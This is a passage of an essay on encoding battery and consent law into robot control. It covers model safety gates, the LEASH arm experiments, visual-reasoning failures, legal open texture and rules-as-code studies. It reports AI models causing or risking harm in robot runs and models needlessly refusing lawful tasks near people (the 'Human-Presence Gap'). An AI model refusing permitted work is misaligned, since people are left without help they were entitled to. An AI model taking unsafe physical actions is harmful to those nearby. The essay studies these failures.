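| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Of these, asking for help matters most for consent, because the right answer is often "unknown".

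A care home couldn't use ER 2 to decide when a robot may touch Edith, because Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical work and lists healthcare as an example. Utomo adds that Google requires developers to keep identifiable people away from the robot until those people have been told about the recording and consented to it. A robot in a hospital corridor would therefore need visitors' consent to filming before it could judge whether they would accept a tap.

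*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent general models controlling a robot arm on 92 simulated tasks and 13 real ones. A run counted as harmful if it caused harm or risked it, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand. Without extra safeguards, 9 to 77 per cent of runs were harmful, depending on the model and the setting.

The team then gave the models a written safety policy and added three gates that apply it. The first gate checks the task, the second checks each action, and the third checks again just before the robot pours something or opens its gripper. Each gate returns a safety score, and the program blocks anything that scores at or below a threshold.

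| Model controlling the arm | Setting | Harmful runs without safeguards | With policy and gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | simulation | 11.2% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | simulation | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | simulation | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | real arm | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | real arm | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

This is the best evidence so far that a model can enforce a written rule on a moving robot. But 13 runs are very few, and seeing no harm in them is compatible with a true harm rate of about 1 in 5. A designer could also use the third gate for the consent check that Edith's robot runs just before contact.

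Models controlling the real arm also refused some tasks needlessly. With the gates, four of the five models completed 11 of the 13 real tasks safely. All four refused to move a cleaver around a person's hand or hand someone a small knife. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues call this the "Human-Presence Gap". It would be a serious fault in a robot that washes and dresses people, since all its tasks involve a person.

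Speed depends heavily on the kind of model. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds for each gate, and a task needed ten or more checks. Edith reaches the stairs in 8 seconds, so the team used "decision models", which return a score without writing any text. With these, the average simulated run for the two strongest GPT models took 249 seconds instead of 245.

### Seeing and reasoning

If a model misjudges a contact, it may have misapplied the rule or misread the picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, though only 58 per cent of the questions included an image, so the questions with images were harder.

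The most common mistake, at 31 per cent of wrong answers, was misjudging a position, direction or path. A contact test depends on such judgments, for instance whether a hand will land on the forearm or the upper arm. Partly hidden objects contributed to 16 per cent of the failures the team analysed, and a blanket hides most of a person in bed.

Letting the model reason for longer hardly improves its performance on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. A designer who worries that an elbow may be hidden from the camera should add a second camera or a touch sensor instead of increasing the model's reasoning effort.

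Other results are consistent with this. In tests by Jindal and colleagues in September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in an average of 92 per cent of written scenarios. With video, Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy was 27 percentage points lower and GPT-5's was 40 points lower. In Google's newer chart, all three current models were better at following safety instructions than at detecting people nearby.

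Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 also misjudges when events happen in a video, by an average of 0.96 seconds. If a robot relied on ER 2 to detect when a patient starts to pull away, a hand moving at 0.44 metres per second would travel 42 centimetres in 0.96 seconds.

The robot arm experiments are evidence on the other side. The gates had no better view of the table than the planning model, which also received depth measurements, yet with them GPT-6 Astra's harmful runs fell from 11 per cent to none. So at least some of the earlier harm happened because the model hadn't checked its plan against a rule, even though it could see the cup and the power strip underneath. The 73 per cent is also a rough figure, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that some model had already failed and used another model to sort the errors.

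None of this shows that models reason well about consent, which *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't cover. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers it reports, the model missed a detail that changed the question, and either answered the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A model might make the same mistake about consent. For example, it might call a tap on the shoulder lawful because it usually is, even though the woman told the robot ten minutes ago not to touch her. A company can test for this error by taking decided cases, changing one fact at a time, and checking that the verdict changes only when it should.

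### Asking the same question in other words

A predicate that compares a force with 140 newtons gives the same answer every time. Kelly and colleagues tested how consistent language models are by grouping questions into families of four close variants and asking each variant four times. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 86 per cent of families. For Claude Opus 5.5, the two figures were 91 and 63 per cent.

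About half of this shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, so repeating the question would not have exposed the error. Using different variants works better, because a model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail the others. A robot could therefore ask about a contact in several ways and treat any disagreement among the answers as "unknown". Adding a second model from another company may help less than hoped, because different models tended to fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

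However, the variants in that study often came with a different picture. If a robot asks four questions about one photo in which a pillow hides the patient's elbow, all four answers may be wrong for the same reason.

Repeating a verdict years later is even harder. According to Utomo, Google scheduled ER 1.6 to shut down on 31 August 2026, four months after its release. If Edith's family sues in 2030, the care home's supplier can still run the code that checked the force, but may not be able to run the model that judged the grip inoffensive. The log should therefore keep the images, the prompt, the model's version and its score. It should also keep the model's stated reason, although that may not be what produced the verdict.

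### Whose customs the model has learned

American juries judge offence by current social norms. A model has learned from text written in many countries over many decades, so its idea of an ordinary greeting may not match the norms of any one place. The designer can write "Leeds, 2026" in the prompt, but needs to test whether this changes the verdicts in the right direction. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend one constitution for everyone, because rules have to fit the local law and culture.

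Models may also apply different customs to different people. Hundt and colleagues looked for discrimination in tasks such as deciding how close a robot should stand to someone, which facial expression to show and whom to rescue. They also cite an earlier study in which a robot's image software identified Black people as "human" less often than people of other races. With such software, the predicate "this movement will touch a person" would be wrong more often for Black people, even before the robot checked for consent.

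A company could describe the same contact to the model many times, varying only the person's race, religion, age or disability. Some changes in the verdict would be justified, because age can affect whether a contact is offensive and a woman's known religious objection should count. But if the model approves a tap for one visitor and rejects it for another solely because of her race, the company should not use it.

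### Fixed limits around the model's judgment

Designers can combine predicates with a model. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists systems in which rules, ordinary code, vision-language models or people check a robot's work before, during or after a movement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety in general terms and triggers separate low-level systems, for example to avoid collisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are in different places.

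For contact with people, a cautious combination would let the model object to a touch but never overrule a fixed limit:

```
refused, force above the set maximum, or
intimate region without express consent   →  NO; the model isn't consulted
the model objects                         →  UNKNOWN; ask the person
the model doesn't answer within 1 second  →  UNKNOWN; ask the person
the model has no objection                →  run the remaining tests
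```

The model can then detect the sling but cannot override a recorded "no". In an emergency, the robot should skip the model and rely on the distances and speeds, because a one-second delay could kill the worker.

A veto makes the robot refuse more often. Suppose the fixed tests let through 2 per cent of forbidden contacts and the model catches four-fifths of those, leaving 0.4 per cent. If the model also objects to a tenth of lawful contacts, the robot has to stop and ask each time. That is tolerable when Ruth is choosing a blouse, but not if it happens at every stroke of the cloth. One robot service that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tested caused no harm but safely completed only 28 per cent of its tasks.

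Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose another kind of fixed limit, which caps how independently a robot may act according to how closely it touches people. When a robot gives physical assistance, someone has to supervise it live. For clinical actions on the body, it may only help a health professional, under continuous supervision. These caps apply no matter how well the robot's model scores on a benchmark. The proposal comes from a company, is untested, and uses thresholds that the company itself suggests.

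In one example, a care-home resident asks a robot for her insulin. She is clearly willing, so a model that checked only for consent would not flag the request. The robot should still decline and tell a nurse, because giving medication is outside its authority. The cap on physical assistance also has a drawback, because if Ruth's morning wash needs a carer's attention throughout, the home saves very little by having the robot do it.

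## What in the law resists encoding

A robot can follow a rule against handing out insulin because the rule specifies a task, which a program can check against a list, but the word "offensive" doesn't specify a task, a force or a part of the body. Critics have raised several objections to turning such words into code, and some are much more serious for a contact test than others.

### Open texture

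In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a bicycle or a pair of roller skates is one, and examining the skates more closely won't settle the question. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He later wrote that legal language has an "open texture", meaning that nobody has decided in advance how it applies to unforeseen cases.

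He gave two reasons why better drafting can't fix this. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and when they haven't imagined a case, they haven't decided what they want to happen in it. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has never weighed the quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so somebody has to make that choice when a child brings one to the park.

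Both reasons apply to "offensive". Spitting in someone's face is clearly offensive, and a polite tap on the shoulder clearly isn't. But no settled custom covers a robot waiter brushing crumbs off a diner's collar, or a security robot lifting a visitor's fringe so that its camera can see her face. People also haven't decided whether being handled by a machine is more or less offensive than being handled by a stranger. Some patients might well prefer a robot for an intimate wash, because no other person has to be in the room.

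The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that even a rule's core cases depend on its purpose. He imagined people who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it disturbs nobody. Similarly, a robot touching the bare chest of a woman it has never met looks like a core case of offensive contact, but not if her heart has stopped and the robot is attaching defibrillator pads. A program that identifies offensive contact by body part would get this wrong unless it first checked for an emergency.

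Unlike "vehicle", "reasonable" has no core of obvious examples, because lawmakers use it to leave the weighing of circumstances to a judge or jury. An engineer who replaces "reasonably believes that she consents" with "probability of consent above 0.95" has weighed the circumstances in advance and set the same threshold for every touch, from a tap to a haircut.

Hart thought rules were useful despite their open texture, because most uses of a word fall in its core. A program can likewise answer the clear cases and return "unknown" for the rest, but it first has to detect that a case is unclear. A program with no predicate for slings would treat a visitor with an injured arm in a sling as a clear case.

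### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

Open texture should hardly matter for a speed limit, because software can compare the limit directly with a measured speed. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this with 52 programmers, in an experiment later described in a chapter of the collection *Robot Law*. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy. Each had two weeks to write a program that issued mock speeding tickets.

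The programmers worked with speeds recorded by a Toyota Prius's onboard computer during an hour's commute, and with a realistic set of speed limits for the route. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. A typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in an hour. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) adds that the route had at most two police cars on any day, and often none.

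The programmers had to settle matters that a speed limit leaves open, such as whether a driver who stays above the limit for ten minutes has committed one offence or hundreds, and whether to overlook the few miles per hour that most police officers would. The car exceeded the limit on hills even with cruise control set to the limit, so a strict program would fine a driver for something she could hardly control. The researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads where their own programs issued the tickets. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all said no except one, who would agree if she could add a secret exception for herself.

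If a robot reads its touch sensors 200 times a second and rests its hand on Edith's arm for 3 seconds, it records contact 600 times. A programmer who limits the robot to one tap has to decide whether this is 1 touch or 600, and how long the hand must stay away before another contact counts as a new touch. Lord Goff gave no figure for either in his remarks on persistent tapping.

The students had no legal training, and much of the wide variation between their programs came from a single choice about what to count. The written specification reduced the differences but did not remove them. A robotics company could also reduce such differences by writing its choices down, having a lawyer check them and testing every program on the same examples. But whoever writes the specification has to interpret the law. The researchers warned against leaving that to outside contractors, because details that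 look minor need a decision from someone with the authority to make rules.

### When lawyers write the code

People with legal training still have to make these choices. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia separately encoded parts of the country's Copyright Act. They used a language based on defeasible deontic logic, which combines ranked rules, like those for the forklift, with operators for duties and permissions. In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, including one for research or study. They then met for two hours to agree on the main terms, which correspond to predicates, before encoding other sections in the second week.

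The team then counted how many terms and rules each pair of coders shared, as a percentage of the average number they had written:

| | Week 1, working alone | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Shared rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Shared terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Shared rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Tidying meant making names and tenses uniform and repairing rules that would not run. Even the tidied figures probably exaggerate the disagreement, because one coder might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule while another splits it into two rules that always give the same result. Three people are also too few to show how much such a meeting would help elsewhere.

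Some of the differences, however, changed the meaning of the encoded law. One coder put "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court has considered research and study separately. Where the law requires a decision-maker to consider certain matters, one of the three coders recorded those matters as plain facts instead of duties. A team that encodes battery could easily hold a similar two-hour meeting. If one programmer's `touch` includes contact through clothing and another's doesn't, every rule that uses the word will differ.

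Coders who agree on how to encode a law can still be wrong. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) observed 15 teams turning part of the American bankruptcy statute into a tool that gives legal advice. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Even when a law student had helped, the tools mostly gave incorrect advice and made the law stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice these errors.

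Escher and colleagues trace the errors to different habits of reasoning. Computer scientists tend to look for a closed set of rules, while lawyers also consider purposes and consequences. In a contact test, erring towards strictness would usually be safer, except in an emergency.

These participants were students, and professionals may do better. Still, researchers have largely stopped treating the encoding of law as mechanical. In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) describe a move from literal translation to strategies of interpretation. Merigoux (2022) points out in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that the machine cannot reason about law, so the programmer has to capture both the letter and the intent of the law.

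### Deciding before the facts are in

Courts judge in hindsight, an objection a reader raised to Szabo in 2006. They also hear both sides, can wait for a medical report, and decide one case at a time, while a robot has only the evidence from its own sensors.

Hartzog and colleagues make a similar point about traffic. A programmer has to decide in advance how a system will respond to every situation, including those where breaking the rule is right, such as speeding to get someone to hospital. A human driver can raise a defence of necessity afterwards. Sensor data can also be wrong about what happened. A self-driving car that slides through a stop sign on snow may record that it stopped because its wheels stopped turning. Similarly, a robot might record that it had let go of Edith because its gripper had opened, while her sleeve was still caught on a finger.

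The legal result can depend on facts known only after the contact. The schoolboy in *Vosburg* was liable for an injury he had not foreseen, and no test that runs before a kick can account for an injury that nobody could predict.

Like a robot, a person has to decide before touching someone, and the law provides rules for that moment. Apparent consent, presumed consent and the emergency doctrine all depend on what the actor could reasonably believe at the time. A robot's designer can spend months on a decision that a rescuer at the kerb has to make in half a second. She can replay recorded near misses, have one lawyer defend the robot's grip and another argue against it, and add the result to the test cases. She cannot consult the person the robot will touch in advance, which is one more reason for the robot to ask whenever there is time.

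Once people know that Edith fell, they will tend to think her fall was easier to predict than it was. A log of the probabilities the robot calculated beforehand would help a court correct for this hindsight bias.

### Rules with a date and a place

An encoding that was entirely right for Leeds in 2026 would need partial revision for Naples, and for Leeds in 2036. Hartzog and colleagues quote Plato's argument that no law can be best for everyone, because people and their actions differ and human affairs rarely stay the same. The Restatement's rule on unusually sensitive people went through three versions between 2015 and 2019.

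Software is easier to update than people's habits. A manufacturer can send a new rule to every robot overnight, whereas a nurse who trained in 1990 may keep some old habits for decades.

A harder problem is that robots will help create the customs they follow. If a company's robots tap a million people a day and few people bother to complain, such taps may come to count as everyday contact and therefore become lawful, although nobody agreed to them. A designer who updated the rule from the robots' records would count resignation as acceptance. She would learn more by also surveying people who go out of their way to avoid the robots.

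Hartzog and colleagues also worry that perfect enforcement would stop the law from changing, since societies sometimes need people to break bad laws, as Gandhi and Martin Luther King did. That is a good argument against having machines enforce every law on people, but it doesn't justify a robot touching anyone unlawfully.

### Who gets to decide

Even if a rule is sensible, current and local, it is one the company has set. An engineer who sets a threshold for offensive contact is making a jury's decision before anyone has complained.

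Hildebrandt argues that people always have to attribute a meaning to a legal norm. The freedom to contest that meaning protects those whom the norm binds. She asks whether, once norms are part of a software system, this freedom will belong to a democratic legislature or to the system's developers and providers. *Conclusions*, from the COHUBICOL research project on computational law, adds that people need both a chance to contest a decision and an independent court to end the dispute.

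A resident who disagrees with a threshold of 0.95 has nobody to argue with when the robot reaches out to touch them. Penney and Schneier, in *AI and Microdirectives*, ask how anyone could cross-examine a computer, or understand enough machine-made rules to challenge its interpretation of the law. They are writing about automated enforcement against citizens, which is far more threatening than a robot that limits its own actions.

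A mistake in software can also affect more people than a mistake in court. A jury that misjudges a handshake affects mainly the two people in the case. Legal errors in Robodebt, an automated Australian welfare system, led the government to demand repayment of hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe. The resulting settlement was worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

In the engineer's defence, her decision binds only the robot. A court can still find that the contact was unlawful or the product defective, and employers already write rules about touching for their human staff without consulting a jury. This defence is fairly strong for injuries but weak for offence. Hardly anyone will sue over an unwelcome pat that caused no injury, so in most such cases nobody will review the engineer's decision.

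A company can give back some of this power by publishing its thresholds and asking residents and their families about doubtful cases. When Shay and her colleagues presented their experiment, the law professor Harry Surden cited YouTube's automatic removal of videos, which often affects lawful ones, and said that appealing should be as easy as getting something removed. For a robot, this means that Ruth should be able to complain about a touch by telling the robot, without having to find a form.

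Variable names matter too, because people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a malfunction, a tendency Hartzog and colleagues describe as "automation bias". A manager who sees `battery = false` in a log may dismiss a resident's complaint without looking further. The Australian team recommended qualified names, such as `potentialCopyrightInfringement`. For a contact test, `no_objection_found` would be more accurate.

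### Lawful but unwelcome

A robot could pass every test for battery and still treat people badly. It could wake Ruth at 5:30 for a wash she has agreed to, because that time suits the laundry. It could pass within a centimetre of Edith's face forty times a day, slowly enough that it never threatens contact. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* distinguishes a law's literal meaning, which marks the formal boundary of what is legal, from its spirit. It argues that people may hold someone culpable for violating the spirit alone.

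This problem may be worse with robots than with people. Most people stay well inside the law without thinking about it, because they are kind, shy or busy. But a planner that minimises time will usually move as fast as a speed limit allows, because its objective gives no credit for moving more slowly.

Some unlawful contacts are acceptable. A man who grabs a friend's sleeve to stop her leaving a party early may technically commit battery, but she will almost certainly forgive him. Hartzog and colleagues argue that lawmakers write many laws on the assumption that the authorities will overlook some violations. The Oxford Uehiro Centre suggests that "strict-ish" liability may be the best policy for some minor offences.

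The case for leniency is weaker for a robot's own movements, because nobody has to pay 500 fines when a robot refrains from touching someone. But if the robot stopped for 500 doubtful readings during Ruth's wash, she would get very cold.

The law should therefore set the outer limit on what the robot does, and other goals should guide it within that limit. The designer could add a penalty on speed that starts rising well below the speed limit, so that the arm slows down unless there is a reason to hurry. Ruth's routine could determine when the robot offers a wash.

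### The case for encoding

The designer has to limit the robot's movements in any case. If she doesn't write a rule about touching, the robot's training or its planner's objective will set the limit, and nobody outside the company will be able to read it or object to it.

Many contacts are clear cases. Suppose a robot plans 1,000 contacts in a week, and a lawyer would call 900 of them plainly lawful, 20 plainly unlawful and 80 doubtful. The program can permit the 900, block the 20 and have the robot ask about the other 80. If 70 of those 80 were in fact lawful, the robot would ask 70 unnecessary questions that week, or 10 a day.

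Because a test may be stricter than the law, the designer can choose a line that is certainly on the safe side of the legal boundary without finding the boundary exactly. If lawyers disagree about whether a stranger's grip becomes offensive at 10 newtons or at 40, she can forbid the robot to grip strangers at all. A court can't be that cautious, because it would make innocent people pay damages. Forbidding a robot a lawful touch does the robot no injustice, although someone who needed help may suffer.

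A test stricter than the law fails in emergencies, because avoiding contact can also cause harm. When a worker is about to step in front of a forklift, holding back may kill him and grabbing him may injure him. The designer then has to match the test to the legal limit itself, even though that limit is uncertain.

Engineers have turned vague duties into numbers before. The ISO limits on force and pressure, for example, do this for the duty to address the risks of contact. Setting the pressure limits still involved a choice, because the committee could have used the 50th percentile of the Mainz pain thresholds instead of the 75th. But that choice rests on measurements, and other engineers can criticise it and the committee can revise it. Shay and her colleagues proposed a similar body to set standards for automated law enforcement, and wanted the code to be open to inspection. A committee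 setting standards for offensive contact would have far less to measure than the ISO committee did.

A court ruling can also have a wider effect on robots than on people. If a judge decides that a robot's way of steadying people is unlawful, the manufacturer can change it in every robot it has sold, whereas a hospital that loses a similar case has to retrain its staff one by one.

### Which concepts survive translation

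Tax law is easier to encode than the law of harmful contact. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for expressing the French tax code clause by clause. Lawmakers invented taxable income and defined it largely by arithmetic, so a program that does the arithmetic captures most of the concept. Pain and embarrassment exist independently of the law, and no statute can define either completely.

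Surden argues, in the summary that Escher and colleagues give, that a law suits computation if officials have so little room for choice that its results are predictable. Battery is mixed in this respect. Its concepts survive well if they refer to a physical event or to something a person has said, and badly if they refer to a state of mind or leave a judgement to the community:

| Concept | How well it survives | Why |
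|---|---|---|
| Contact | well | it is a physical event that sensors and geometry can often predict |
| Exceptions and their order | well | they are a matter of logic once a lawyer has ranked them |
| Limits of a recorded consent | well | the robot can list the actions, places and times and read them back |
| Refusal | well for a plain "no" | the robot can hear it, but may misjudge how much it covers |
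| Restraint | fairly well | a closed gripper or a blocked path is visible, but a person's fear of walking past is not |
| Bodily harm | partly | the force limits come from studies of adults, and the law sets no minimum injury |
| Substantial certainty | partly | simulations can estimate a frequency, but courts give no threshold |
| Emergency | partly | the robot can measure the time left, but not whether the help justifies the intrusion |
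| Actual consent | badly | only the person knows whether she is willing |
| Offence | badly | it depends on customs and relationships that a jury has to weigh |
| Reasonableness | badly | lawmakers chose the word in order to leave the judgement open |

Better sensors will help most with the concepts in the middle of the table, for example by distinguishing a frail arm from a strong one. They will help less with offence and hardly at all with reasonableness. Judges and legislators could have written exact limits for both, but chose to leave the decision to whoever hears the case.
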